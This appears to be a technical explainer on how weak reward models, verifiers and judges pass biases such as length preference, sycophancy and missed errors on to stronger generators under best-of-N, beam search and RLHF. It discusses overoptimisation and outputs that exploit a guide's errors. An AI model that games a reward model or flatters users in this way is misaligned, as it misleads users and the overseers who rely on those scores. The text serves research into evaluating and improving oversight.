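# Do weak guide models pass their biases and blind spots to the strong models they steer?

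## What does it mean for a strong model to inherit a weak guide's errors?

Developers often use one AI model to steer another. In a common arrangement, a large language model drafts several answers to a question, a smaller model scores them, and the user sees only the highest-scoring one. The smaller model is cheap to run and may have learned things about human taste that the larger one did not. It also makes mistakes, and some of them affect which of the larger model's answers the user sees.

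Suppose the small scorer gives higher scores to longer answers. Someone asks how hot the oven should be for a roast chicken, and the large model writes four drafts. Three give only a temperature and a cooking time. The fourth adds three paragraphs about brining, so it gets the top score and the user receives it. If each draft has a 25% chance of rambling, the large model on its own rambles 25% of the time. With the scorer choosing among four drafts, the user gets a rambling answer about 68% of the time, because that is the chance that at least one draft rambles.

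*Beyond Reward Hacking* (2025) defines length bias as a tendency to favour longer responses because of spurious correlations in the training data, and suggests that the people who compared answers may have mistaken length for thoroughness. The bias also appeared in *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), where a scorer with 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) pushed a model of the same size towards longer outputs, while a 72-billion-parameter scorer kept lengths much steadier.

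The generator is the model that writes, and the guide is the model or program that steers it. A reward model is a guide trained on people's preferences to score each answer. A verifier estimates whether an answer, or one step of it, is correct. A judge is a language model prompted to score or compare answers.

A guide can rank finished answers, as the chicken scorer does. If the generator writes N drafts and the top-scoring one is used, the method is called best-of-N. A guide can also score the steps of unfinished answers, so that a search drops unpromising lines early. It can adjust the generator's probabilities during writing, making some words (or, in an image, some pixels) more likely and others less likely. It can also label training examples for the generator or provide rewards during its training. Niu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence*,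 class best-of-N, search and re-ranking as extra computation that typically leaves no lasting change in the model. Labels and training rewards do change the model lastingly, so errors in them can remain in the generator after the guide is no longer used.

### Random and systematic errors

How a guide's mistakes affect the strong model depends largely on whether they follow a pattern. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes random from systematic errors in verifiers. Errors are random if, among answers with the same true verdict, the chance of a mistake is the same for every question and answer, as when a verifier flips 10% of its verdicts at random. They are systematic if that chance depends on the question or the answer, as when a verifier passes any answer that contains a certain keyword.

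People usually summarise a verifier by its false-positive rate, the share of wrong answers it accepts, and its true-positive rate, the share of correct answers it accepts. Under random error, both rates stay the same however the generator's writing changes, but under systematic error they can shift because the generator may more often write the keyword that triggers the error. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) applies the same distinction to 58 studies of training with automatic checkers and states that a model can learn to trigger or avoid a systematic error, but not a random one.

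The distinction between random and systematic error also matters in best-of-N, which involves no learning. A guide with only random error is equally likely to pick any of four equally good drafts, so the outputs are not longer on average than the drafts. Its errors lower quality because it sometimes picks a bad draft, but they do not push the output towards any particular feature.

An error is random in this sense if it isn't tied to any recognisable feature of the answer, even if the reward model gives that answer the same wrong score every time. Errors that look random today may turn out to follow a feature that nobody had thought to check.

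A weak guide's overall accuracy isn't enough to predict how much error a strong model will inherit from it. *Accuracy Is Not Value* (Li and Cai, 2026) constructs a simplified mathematical case in which a student model learns from weak supervisors. In two versions of the case, the supervisors have the same average squared error, 5, but the student's error is 3 in one version and 6 in the other, depending on whether the supervisors' largest errors lie in a direction the student can represent.

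### Biases and blind spots

A guide has a bias if it systematically favours or penalises a feature that does not bear on quality, such as length. It has a blind spot if it systematically fails to notice a kind of fault.

Missing steps seem to be a blind spot for many judges. In *Models Verify Sufficiency, Not Validity*, Madiraju (2026) gave four language models of roughly 2 to 26 billion parameters worked solutions with a required step deleted, and they passed between 78% and 99% of them. The largest model did worse than the smallest. Madiraju points out that passing such a solution is defensible, because the judges were asked whether the answer follows and a reader can often infer the deleted step. Similarly, *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) reports that omissions were harder for models to detect than contradictions or fabrications.

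"Blind spot" is also used more loosely. *Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots* (Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju, 2026) defines the blind-spot rate as the fraction of the generator's wrong answers that the verifier accepts, which is the verifier's false-positive rate. This rate is useful for estimating how many errors reach users. If 20% of answers are wrong and the verifier accepts half of those, one user in ten gets a wrong answer without warning. But the rate includes random slips as well as real blind spots, and only a breakdown by type of fault can separate them.

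A reward model used as a guide may give longer answers higher scores without being biased toward length, because the longer answers in the sample may have been better. *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) therefore defines a reward model's response to a feature as a causal effect: the average change in score if one could change that feature of an answer and hold everything else fixed. This definition separates the effect of length from the effects of other features that accompany it in the data. Even a real effect of length is a bias only when length doesn't matter to the reader, and it does matter to someone who asks for a full tutorial.

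### What "weak" means

In this literature, a "weak" guide can mean one that is smaller than the generator, is less accurate at the task, or has less information. These traits do not always go together.

A small guide can be more accurate than a larger model. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) reports that a reward model with 1.7 billion parameters averaged 75.2 over seven benchmarks, while an older one with 70 billion averaged 73.8. In weak-to-strong generalization, a strong student trains on a weaker teacher's labels and ends up more accurate than the teacher, but the "weak" teacher may be more accurate at first. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025), the teacher is more accurate than the student until the student has trained on its labels.

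A guide can have less information than the strong model without being smaller or less capable. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024), language models debated in front of a judge. On reading tasks, only the debaters could see the source article. On mathematics and logic tasks, the judge had the same information as the debaters and was weaker only when it was a less capable model. When Gemini Pro 1.5 judged a debate between two copies of itself about an article it could not see, it was as capable as the debaters but less informed. Such a judge is likely to miss errors about the article whatever its size. Showing it the article would help, but using a larger model might not.

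### Inherited bias as a difference between two guides

Counting the long answers in a steered model's output does not settle how many of them are the guide's doing. That takes a comparison with something that did not happen, namely the same generator steered by the same guide without the error:

inherited bias = (frequency of the feature under the actual guide) − (frequency of the feature under the same guide with that error removed)

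A hypothetical example shows why this particular comparison is needed. Three systems each write four drafts per question and deliver the one the guide scores highest. Some drafts cite a paper that does not exist, and the rest cite nothing. In all three systems, 34% of the delivered answers contain an invented reference. The repaired guide picks a draft without an invented reference whenever the four include one.

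| What happened | No guide | Actual guide | Repaired guide | Inherited bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The generator already had the fault | 34% | 34% | 34% | 0 points |
| The guide added the fault | 10% | 34% | 0% | 34 points |
| The guide failed to remove the fault | 34% | 34% | 1% | 33 points |

When the generator already had the fault, it is concentrated in particular questions. On 34% of questions, perhaps obscure ones, every draft contains an invented reference, so no guide can choose a draft without one.

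In the case where the guide added the fault, each draft has a 10% chance of containing an invented reference. The guide cannot distinguish real references from invented ones, and it picks a draft with a reference whenever there is one. With four drafts, the chance that at least one contains an invented reference is 1 − 0.9⁴, or about 34%.

In the case where the guide failed to remove the fault, each of the four drafts has a 34% chance of containing an invented reference. The guide's choice among them doesn't depend on their references, so the output also has a 34% chance of containing one. A guide that rejected drafts with invented references would fail only when all four drafts contained one, which happens about 1% of the time.

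Comparing the steered model with the unsteered one is the obvious way to measure inheritance, but it misses faults that the guide should have caught and let through. In the table, the differences are 0, 24 and 0 points, so the guide that let such a fault through would count as having passed on no error. The comparison does suit Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), who use it in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* to test whether training on human preferences makes a model more likely to agree with a user's mistaken belief.

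Inherited bias is the sum of the two comparisons, what the guide added (actual guide minus no guide) and what it left in (no guide minus repaired guide). For the guide that favours references, 24 of the 34 points come from that preference, which is a bias. The other 10 come from a blind spot, since even without the preference the guide cannot recognise an invented reference.

An error that the guide merely overlooks can still count as inherited, even though the generator made it unaided. The guide's blind spot makes the difference between 34% and 1%, and a developer deciding whether to improve the guide needs to know that. One can fairly object that the definition becomes too broad if the guide is compared with a perfect one, because every mistake that better steering could have prevented would then count as inherited. The comparison should therefore be with a guide in which only one named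 error has been repaired.

A guide and a generator may also share a fault because they were built from the same base model. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) finds that reward models built from Meta's Llama favour words of agency (roughly, getting things done), that those built from Google's Gemma favour words of communion (roughly, warmth towards others), and that these biases come from the base models. If a Llama reward model steers a Llama generator, the output may well favour agency. Some of that bias would be there without the guide, so a resemblance between the two models is poor evidence that the guide passed the bias on.

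Researchers don't have the repaired guide, but they can sometimes approximate it. *BiasReducer* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) edits reward models whose last step multiplies an internal representation of the answer by a fixed list of weights. It estimates which direction in that representation correlates with a feature such as length, then subtracts part of the weights' component along that direction. Running best-of-N with the original reward model and then with the edited one approximates the contrast in the definition. In the paper's own comparison, the guide has 7 billion parameters and the generators have 3 and 4 billion, so it tests the method but provides little evidence about weak guides. A direction that correlates with length may also carry some real information about quality, in which case the edited guide differs from the original by more than one error.

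### Optimisation pressure and KL divergence

How much of a guide's bias reaches the output depends on optimisation pressure, meaning how strongly the system optimises for the guide's score. In best-of-N, this pressure grows with N, the number of drafts the guide chooses from. In other methods, it depends on the search width, the guidance scale (how strongly the guide shifts the probabilities) or the length of training. If a guide favours drafts with references and the generator invents a reference in 10% of drafts, the share of outputs with an invented reference is 10% with one draft, 34% with four, 81% with sixteen and over 99% with sixty-four, even though the guide hasn't changed. Shapira and colleagues note that, in general, pressure can amplify a bias in the reward but does not create one. Selection also cannot add a feature that no draft contains.

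Optimising a strong model too much against a guide such as a reward model eventually hinders performance on the true objective. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) named this effect overoptimisation. The strong model can inherit the guide's biases well before that point, while its answers are still improving overall.

Since N, search width and training length are hard to compare, researchers often measure how far each one moves the steered outputs from the unsteered ones. The usual measure is Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. To compute it, they divide each answer's probability under steering by its probability without steering, take the logarithm, and average over the answers that the steered system produces. The result is zero if steering changes nothing. In the example with four drafts, answers with an invented reference are 3.4 times as likely and the rest somewhat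 less likely, which gives a KL divergence of about 0.2. For best-of-N in general, *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) cites an upper limit of log N − (N − 1)/N, which is about 0.6 for four drafts and 3.2 for sixty-four.

KL divergence can serve as a constraint as well as a measurement. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) formulates the problem as maximizing the score from an imperfect reward model while keeping the average divergence below a limit K. A tight limit restricts the effect a bias can have.

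Limiting divergence does not prevent a strong model from inheriting a guide's blind spots. The guide that ignored references did not change how often invented ones appeared, so the divergence on that feature was zero while the inherited bias was 33 points. A tight limit can also prevent a good guide from correcting errors. Reducing invented references from 34% to 1% requires a divergence of about 0.36, so more of them would remain under any smaller limit.

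## How much of the guide's bias gets through when it only picks among finished answers?

In best-of-N, the generator writes N drafts, choosing words with some randomness so that the drafts differ, and the guide picks one. The generator writes every word the user reads, so the guide's errors can only change how often the user gets each kind of answer.

### Which biases cancel

Some of the guide's errors have no effect at all. Suppose a reward model scores every answer to a tax question two points too low. If one draft deserves a 7 and another deserves a 6, they get a 5 and a 4, and the better draft still wins. More generally, let q(x, y) be the true quality of answer y to prompt x, and let the guide add an error b(x) that depends only on the prompt. The difference between the scores of two drafts is then

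[q(x, y₁) + b(x)] − [q(x, y₂) + b(x)] = q(x, y₁) − q(x, y₂)

and the error drops out. Reward models usually learn from pairs of answers to the same prompt, so their training doesn't pin down this offset in the first place. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* recentres every reward model's scores to make them comparable, and notes that this does not affect best-of-N.

A guide's bias can get through only if the drafts for a prompt differ in the trait the guide favours. A preference for long answers has little effect when every draft runs to about 200 words, but it can have a large effect when the drafts range from 50 words to 800. A generator that writes similar drafts picks up less of the guide's bias, but it also gains less from the guide's good judgement.

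The bias cancels out only if the system compares drafts with one another. If it instead returns the first draft that scores above 6, the reward model that is too harsh on tax questions will reject a draft that deserved a 7.

### A ceiling for rare features

Suppose each of the generator's N drafts has a feature with probability p, independently of the others. The delivered answer can have the feature only if at least one draft does, which happens with probability 1 − (1 − p)^N, so at most that share of delivered answers can have it. A guide reaches this maximum if it ranks every draft with the feature above every draft without it, as the guide that favoured invented references did.

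Most biases are milder than that. The third column of the table below shows the result for a guide that judges quality correctly but gives drafts with the feature a bonus of one standard deviation of quality among the drafts. Quality follows a bell curve, and in both cases 1% of drafts have the feature.

| Drafts (N) | Ceiling | With a bonus of one standard deviation | Upper limit on KL divergence |
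|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% | 0 |
| 4 | 4% | 2% | 0.6 |
| 16 | 15% | 4% | 1.8 |
| 64 | 47% | 7% | 3.2 |
| 256 | 92% | 10% | 4.5 |

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) notes that a larger N may make it easier to find outputs that exploit a reward model's errors. How much easier depends heavily on the size of the error. If the guide gives the feature a moderate bonus, the few drafts that have it must still beat the best of the others, and the best of 255 drafts is usually very good. If the guide puts the feature above everything else, a draft that has it will win however good the others are.

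The ceiling also drops if the feature is concentrated in certain prompts. If one prompt in ten produces it in 10% of drafts and the others never do, the average is still 1%, but the ceiling is 8% with 16 drafts and can't exceed 10% however many drafts there are.

The last column of the table comes from a short calculation. Take the share u of the generator's possible answers that the guide would score below the delivered one. Without steering, u is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. With steering, the winner falls below a given u only if all N drafts do, which has probability u^N, so steering multiplies the probability of an answer at u by N·u^(N−1). The KL divergence is the average logarithm of that factor over the delivered answers:

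log N + (N − 1) × (average of log u) = log N − (N − 1)/N

because the average of log u among the winners is −1/N. The calculation assumes that the guide never gives two different drafts the same score and that the generator never repeats itself. When it does repeat itself, the true divergence is smaller, and *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) proves that the formula is an upper limit.

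The formula depends only on the number of drafts, N, so its value at N = 16 is the same for a perfect guide and a badly biased one. Limiting this quantity in best-of-N therefore only limits the number of drafts.

### Verifiers that accept or reject

Some guides pass or fail each answer instead of scoring it. Unit tests, for example, run a generated program on sample inputs and check its outputs. The system can keep generating answers until one passes, then deliver that one.

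Let p now stand for the generator's accuracy on a question. Of all its answers, a share p·TPR are correct and accepted, where TPR is the verifier's true-positive rate. A share (1 − p)·FPR are wrong and accepted, where FPR is its false-positive rate. So

accuracy of accepted answers = p·TPR / (p·TPR + (1 − p)·FPR)

Suppose a generator is right half the time, and a verifier accepts 90% of correct answers (its TPR) and 20% of wrong ones (its FPR). Out of 100 answers, the verifier accepts 45 of the 50 correct ones and 10 of the 50 wrong ones, so 45/55, or about 82%, of accepted answers are correct. Drawing more answers makes it likelier that one will pass, but doesn't make a passing answer likelier to be correct. If the system draws a fixed batch and delivers a random accepted answer (or any answer if none passes), accuracy is 50% with one answer, 68% with two, 79% with four and 82% with eight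 or more.

On a harder question, where the generator is right only 10% of the time, the same verifier leaves the accepted answers just 33% accurate.

In *Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport*, Mukherjee, Bullo and colleagues (2025) summarise a verifier by J = TPR − FPR, which is 0.7 in this example. They show that, for a given generator and acceptance rate, the shortfall from the best achievable accuracy shrinks linearly as J rises. But verifiers with the same J can differ in accuracy. One with a TPR of 0.7 and an FPR of zero has the same J as the verifier in this example, yet every answer it accepts is correct, though it needs about 2.9 draws per accepted answer instead of 1.8. When extra draws take little compute, false positives do much more damage than false negatives.

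The FPR also doesn't show which faults get through. Suppose that 40 of the 50 wrong answers contain an arithmetic slip and the other 10 skip a required case. The verifier accepts only 2 of the 40 answers with slips but 8 of the 10 that skip a case, so its FPR is still 0.2. Slips fall from 40% of drafts to about 4% of accepted answers, while skipped cases rise from 10% to about 15%. Skipped cases become more common because the verifier rejects so many other answers, not because it favours them. If it caught skipped cases as reliably as slips, they would make up about 1% of accepted answers, so the inherited bias is roughly 13 percentage points.

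In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) measured the limit for real programs. Their guides were the unit tests that come with HumanEval and MBPP, two collections of short programming tasks. They used the much larger test sets in HumanEval+ and MBPP+ to check which passing programs were correct. The generators included Code Llama 7B, Llama 3.1 models with 8 and 70 billion parameters, and GPT-4o. Each wrote at least 200 programs per task on HumanEval+ and at least 50 on MBPP+.

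With unlimited attempts, resampling would reach an accuracy equal to the share of passing programs that are correct. For many of the weaker models, this limit was below GPT-4o's accuracy on a single attempt, so no amount of resampling against those tests would let them match it. The wrong programs passed because the tests had gaps. One program converted decimals to whole numbers, which the original tests missed because they contained only whole numbers.

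The weaker the model, the lower its limit. Stroebl and colleagues suspect that weaker models understand the tasks less well and so write more fragile programs. That may be right, but the formula predicts a lower limit for weaker models even if their wrong programs pass no more often than those of strong models, because a smaller share of what they write is correct. (Whether the error rates themselves change with the generator's strength is a separate question, taken up later.)

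They also asked how many attempts are worth making if wrong programs do harm. A correct program earned one point, a wrong one that passed lost points, and finding none that passed earned zero. With a four-point penalty, the best number of attempts was at most five for all four Llama 3.1 and Code Llama models they plotted, even when they ignored the computation used. With a high enough penalty, it was best to make no attempts.

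On any one task, a program that passes the verifier is as likely to be correct on the first attempt as on the hundredth. But most easy tasks get a passing program within a few attempts, so further attempts mainly add answers on hard tasks, where a passing program is more likely to be wrong.

Wrong programs that passed also tended to be worse code in other ways, such as ignoring a naming convention the prompt asked for. These results may not fully carry over to other settings, because people wrote the unit tests and the setup assumes that the tests never reject a correct program. A language model acting as verifier would both pass wrong programs and reject correct ones.

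### Why a small trial does not predict a large one

A developer who tests a guide with two or four drafts per question and extrapolates to larger numbers can be badly wrong. In a constructed example, half of the generator's drafts are correct, and the guide ranks correct drafts above wrong ones, except that one draft in a hundred is wrong but contains a phrase that earns it the top score.

| Drafts | Accuracy with a perfect guide | Accuracy with the phrase error |
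|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 75% | 74% |
| 4 | 94% | 90% |
| 8 | over 99% | 92% |
| 16 | over 99% | 85% |
| 64 | over 99% | 53% |
| 256 | over 99% | 8% |

With two drafts, the error lowers the score by one percentage point, which would probably be too small to detect in a trial on a few hundred questions. With 256 drafts, at least one usually contains the phrase, and the guide picks that draft.

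Dorner, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *ROC-n-reroll*, work out the general rule. They use the verifier's ROC curve, which plots the true-positive rate against the false-positive rate as the threshold for acceptance moves from strict to lenient. With two drafts, accuracy depends only on the generator's accuracy p and on the area A under the curve, which is the chance that a random correct answer outscores a random wrong one:

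accuracy with two drafts = p² + 2p(1 − p)·A

In the example, A is 0.98, because 2% of wrong answers contain the phrase. That gives the 74% in the table. With very many drafts, the winner comes from the extreme top of the score range, and the rest of the curve stops mattering. If a correct answer is m times as likely as a wrong one to score that high, accuracy approaches

m·p / (m·p + 1 − p)

which is the formula for accepted answers with m in place of TPR/FPR. For the guide with the phrase error, m is zero because only wrong answers get the top score.

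A small trial mostly measures how the guide ranks ordinary answers, while accuracy with many drafts depends on how it ranks the answers it scores highest. Dorner and colleagues prove that you can learn very little about the second from the first. For any guide whose accuracy levels off below 100%, and any number of drafts at which you stop testing, there are two other guides that match its accuracy as closely as you like up to that point. As the number of drafts grows further, the accuracy of one rises to 100% and the accuracy of the other falls to zero.

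Accuracy can collapse to zero only if the guide, like the one in the example, gives some of its highest scores to answers that are less likely to be correct. If a higher-scoring answer is always at least as likely to be correct, accuracy can't fall as N grows. It may level off early or keep rising to 100%, and you can't tell which from a small trial.

The proof shows that such guides exist but doesn't show that they are common. The experiments give some reason to take the problem seriously. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics questions, Qwen3-1.7B wrote the answers while Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-32B served as guides. The two guides gave the same accuracy with few drafts, but their accuracies diverged as the number of drafts grew. Both guides were larger than the generator, so this tests the mathematical result but doesn't show how weak guides behave.

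One remedy is to let the weak guide decide only the order in which drafts are checked. *Adaptive Generate-Rank-Verify* (Dughmi, Haghifam and Kalayci, 2026) studies systems in which a lightweight reward model ranks the drafts, and a verifier that takes more resources to run, such as a set of hidden tests, checks them from the top down. The system delivers only a draft that has passed. If the verifier is exact, the reward model's errors waste checks but cannot make the output wrong. In the example, the system would check the drafts with the misleading phrase first, reject them, and move on to the rest.

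Their method draws more drafts and runs more checks until one passes. It always found a correct answer to competition mathematics and programming problems that the generator could solve at all. The most efficient fixed schedule that also always succeeded needed, on average, 2.9 times as much drafting and checking for mathematics and 5.5 times as much for programming. The method's efficiency guarantee assumes that higher-scoring drafts are no less likely to pass, and without some assumption of this kind, it can need far more drafting and checking. Checking for correctness also doesn't remove a bias of style. If the reward model favours long answers, the first correct answer checked will tend to be long.

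### The same drafts with an edited guide

The most direct evidence on style biases comes from BiasReducer, Liu and colleagues' method for editing a reward model's final weights. The original and edited guides score the same drafts, so any difference between the answers they pick must come from the edit.

The method covers seven features: length, verbosity, formatting, emoji and exclamation marks, confidence, hedging, and sycophancy (flattering the user or agreeing with a mistaken belief). A small auxiliary network learns which patterns inside the reward model go with each feature. It learns from natural differences between answers and, for most features, from rewrites that add or remove the feature. The method then reduces the weights' dependence on each pattern as much as possible without losing more than two percentage points of accuracy on held-out preference data. For a new set of prompts,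 it picks the features that seem to influence the scores most and combines up to four edits.

In the best-of-N test, the guide was a 7-billion-parameter reward model built on Mistral, and the generators were Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.2-3B. Claude Sonnet 5 rated the quality of the delivered answers from 1 to 10 and judged whether each was unnecessarily verbose. The table compares the original guide with a version of it that has up to four edits.

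| Generator | Drafts | Verbose answers (original → edited) | Average words (original → edited) | Quality (original → edited) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 16 | 65% → 55% | 246 → 221 | 4.84 → 4.97 |
| Qwen3-4B | 64 | 64% → 55% | 253 → 220 | 4.82 → 4.85 |
| Qwen3-4B | 256 | 65% → 59% | 265 → 228 | 4.96 → 4.97 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 16 | 70% → 57% | 263 → 225 | 4.16 → 4.39 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 64 | 72% → 57% | 263 → 218 | 4.54 → 4.58 |
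| Llama-3.2-3B | 256 | 74% → 62% | 267 → 225 | 4.43 → 4.49 |

The edit reduced the share of verbose answers by 6 to 15 percentage points and shortened the average answer by 25 to 45 words, or about 10% to 17%. The drop in word count supports the first result and doesn't depend on Claude's judgement. Quality held steady or rose slightly, so the extra words that the original guide selected for apparently helped users little.

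Verbosity did not rise much with N, although one might expect it to from the argument about optimisation pressure. With the original guide, Qwen3-4B's answers were as verbose with 256 drafts as with 16, and Llama's verbosity rose by only 4 points. Most of the effect may already have been present at 16 drafts. The ceiling is also uninformative here, because verbose drafts are common and the ceiling would be close to 100% for any prompt that produces a fair number of them.

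The guide looked much more biased in a test built to expose the problem. Liu and colleagues collected 1,000 pairs of chatbot answers in which the answer people rejected was at least 30% longer than the one they preferred and had at least as much formatting. The original reward model agreed with people on only 20% of these pairs, and the edited one on 56%. That 36-point improvement is far larger than the change in best-of-N output, probably because drafts from one generator differ less in length than pairs chosen for their difference, so the bias has less effect on which draft is picked.

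The 6 to 15 points are an estimate of the inherited bias and could be too low or too high. The edit may leave some of the bias in place, or it may push the weights past the point where the score no longer varies with a feature, so that the edited guide penalises that feature. The guide was also larger than both generators, so a weaker guide could pass on more or less of its bias.

Liu and colleagues also used the two versions of the guide to train the generators with GRPO, a method that samples a group of answers to each prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. Before training, 53% of Qwen3-4B's answers were verbose, and the average length was 274 words. After training with the original guide, 74% were verbose and the average was 331 words. With the edited guide, 58% were verbose and the average was 285 words. For Llama-3.2-3B, the share of verbose answers rose from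 66% to 70% with the original guide and fell to 55% with the edited one.

The difference between the two guides was therefore about 15 points for both generators, which for Qwen3-4B is larger than in any best-of-N test. Sycophancy also rose under the original guide, from 6% to 8% for Qwen3-4B and from 6% to 11% for Llama. Under the edited guide, it fell to 4% and 3%. The evaluation used only 100 prompts, so each of these changes in sycophancy amounts to a few answers.

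### The size of the reward model and its training data

If a guide's errors get through selection, a better guide should allow more selection before they do harm. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* was the first careful measurement of this. A reward model with 6 billion parameters stood in for human judgement. Smaller reward models, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, learned from its preferences and then steered a generator with 1.2 billion parameters. In best-of-N, the score from the 6-billion-parameter model followed

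R = d(α − βd)

where d is the square root of the KL divergence and α and β depend on the guide. The score first rises with d, peaks at d = α/(2β) and then falls. Larger reward models produced higher scores overall, and more training data also helped. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size were barely better than chance. Moving to a generator with 6 billion parameters reduced the benefit of steering but hardly changed the divergence at which the score peaked.

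If a guide's score were the true score plus independent random noise, and both followed bell curves, a higher guide score would always mean a higher true score on average, though the gain in true score would be smaller than the gain in guide score. Such noise would make selection less effective but couldn't make the output worse, so the fall after the peak must have another cause, such as systematic errors or noise that occasionally produces extreme scores.

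The 2022 work lacked a clear law for the amount of training data. Aouad and colleagues have since supplied one, using reward models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters to choose among up to 8,192 drafts from Qwen3-4B. A 70-billion-parameter reward model provided the preference labels and the final scores. As the number of comparisons M grew from 600 to 300,000, the highest score that selection could reach rose roughly with the square root of log M for guides of all three sizes. If the gain were exactly proportional to the square root of log M, squaring the number of comparisons from 600 to 360,000 would increase the gain by only about 40%. For the smallest guide, a plain logarithm fits almost as well, so the exact form is less certain than the slow growth.

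Their theory also suggests that the amount of selection a guide can support, measured by KL divergence, grows with the logarithm of the number of comparisons relevant to a prompt. In best-of-N, the divergence is roughly log N, so N can grow about in proportion to the number of comparisons. Using more drafts than that risks overoptimisation.

The pattern held for guides with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters, which were weak in the sense that they were smaller than the generator. It also held when random noise changed about a third of the preference labels, but because the noise was random, that test doesn't show what happens when the labels favour long answers. Each paper also used one large reward model both to provide the labels and to score the results, so if that model favours length, a small guide that copies the preference would appear to be choosing better answers.

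## What changes when the guide steers every step of a search?

In best-of-N, the generator finishes every draft before the guide scores any of them, whereas in a search the guide scores unfinished answers and its scores determine which ones the generator continues. A common method for reasoning problems is step-level beam search. The generator writes several possible first steps, the guide scores them, and the system keeps the best few and deletes the rest. The generator then writes several possible next steps for each one kept, and this repeats until the answers are complete.

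A guide that steers every step of a search is called a step-level verifier. It can be a process reward model, which estimates whether the latest step is correct, or an outcome value model, which estimates the chance that the generator will reach a correct answer if it continues from that step. Their estimates can conflict because a correct step may bring the solution no closer.

### A deleted path does not come back

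In best-of-N, the guide scores complete drafts, so it may still choose a good draft whose opening it would underrate on its own. Beam search drops paths that score badly early on, before the guide can score their endings.

Suppose the system keeps only one path, and the guide has a 90% chance at each step of keeping a sound path rather than a faulty one. If the generator never recovers from a faulty step, the chance that the path is still sound after ten steps is 0.9¹⁰, or 35%. Raising that to 90% would require the guide to choose correctly about 99% of the time. Keeping several paths helps, because the search then fails only if the guide discards every sound path. Some tree searches, such as Monte Carlo tree search, can also return to earlier branching points, but they need more computation.

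So far the example involves lost accuracy but no bias. Now suppose that half of the sound solutions use algebra and half use geometry, and that at each step an algebraic path survives with probability 0.95 and a geometric one with probability 0.85. After ten steps, 60% of the algebraic paths and 20% of the geometric ones survive. Overall, 40% of sound paths survive, slightly more than before, but three quarters of the survivors use algebra. This guide would score higher on an accuracy test than the unbiased one. If the guide applied the same preference only once, to finished answers, algebra's share would be 53%.

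Search also puts more optimisation pressure on the generator for the same amount of writing. For example, two systems might each write eighty steps per question. One writes eight complete ten-step drafts and returns the one the guide rates highest, while the other builds a single answer, with the guide picking from eight candidates at each of ten steps. If 10% of the generator's steps contain an irrelevant aside and the guide always prefers more asides, an unsteered answer has one aside on average, the best-of-eight answer has about 2.5, and the answer from the search has about 5.7. The best-of-N ceiling doesn't apply to search, which can assemble an answer unlike any of the eight complete drafts. Best-of-eight has a KL divergence from the unsteered generator of at most 1.2, while search can add that much at every step, up to a total of 12.

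### Where wider search loses correct answers

In *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning*, Yu, Li and Wang (2025) tested beam search with two generators, Mistral 7B and DeepSeekMath 7B, on problems from GSM8K and harder competition problems from MATH. They trained each verifier from a copy of its generator, so the guides were the same size as the generators. They compared beam search with repeated sampling, in which the generator writes independent solutions with no guide. They counted a problem as covered if at least one finished solution was correct.

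When each method produced one finished solution per problem, search with a process reward model covered over 20 percentage points more of GSM8K than repeated sampling did. By 16 solutions it had fallen behind, and at 32 it trailed by about 5 points. On MATH, search with an outcome value model fell behind at 4 solutions and trailed by about 20 points at 32, while search with a process reward model trailed by nearly 30 points at 32. Search fell behind even though it generated far more text, with eight candidates at each step for every path it kept.

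The gap was also wider on harder problems. For DeepSeekMath with an outcome value model and 32 solutions, it was 3 points on the easiest level of MATH and 24 on the hardest. When Yu and colleagues left the hardest level out of the training data, it grew to 33.

To find out whether the generator or the verifier caused the failed searches, they had the generator complete each unfinished path 4 times on GSM8K and 16 times on MATH. They called a path valid if any completion reached the right answer. In 77% to 89% of the failed searches guided by an outcome value model, the generator had produced valid paths but the verifier had ranked all of them too low to be kept. The true share may be somewhat lower, because a flawed path can count as valid if a completion reaches the right answer by luck.

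Adding more candidates did not fix this. In a test of the first step alone, with up to 256 candidates, larger pools contained a valid first step for more problems. But the verifier's success at keeping a valid one rose only slightly, levelled off or fell.

Relying less on the verifier's exact ranking helped. When Yu and colleagues chose the surviving paths at random, giving higher-scoring paths better odds, the share of selections that kept a valid path rose by 2 to 12 points. Having the generator finish each path once and the same verifier score the finished version raised that share by 2 to 6 points. The verifier apparently judges complete solutions better than partial ones.

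Coverage measures how many problems lose all their correct solutions, but not what the lost solutions had in common. The verifier may have cut valid paths more or less at random, or mostly those that used an unusual method.

### Random noise does not explain the worst results

Even a guide with purely random error can do worse as the pool of candidates grows. Dalal, Hallak and colleagues (2026), in *More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt*, model a choice among n candidates, one of which is good while the others are worse by an amount Δ. The guide's score for each candidate is its true quality plus random noise with standard deviation σ. The top-scoring bad candidate is the luckiest of many, which adds about σ√(2 log(n − 1)) to its score. The good candidate gets only one draw of the noise, so on average it gains nothing. Setting the lucky bonus equal to Δ gives an estimate of the largest useful pool:

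n = 1 + exp(Δ² / 2σ²)

The largest useful pool is about 8 candidates when the good candidate's advantage is twice the noise, and about 91 when it is three times the noise, so a modest improvement in the guide allows a much wider search.

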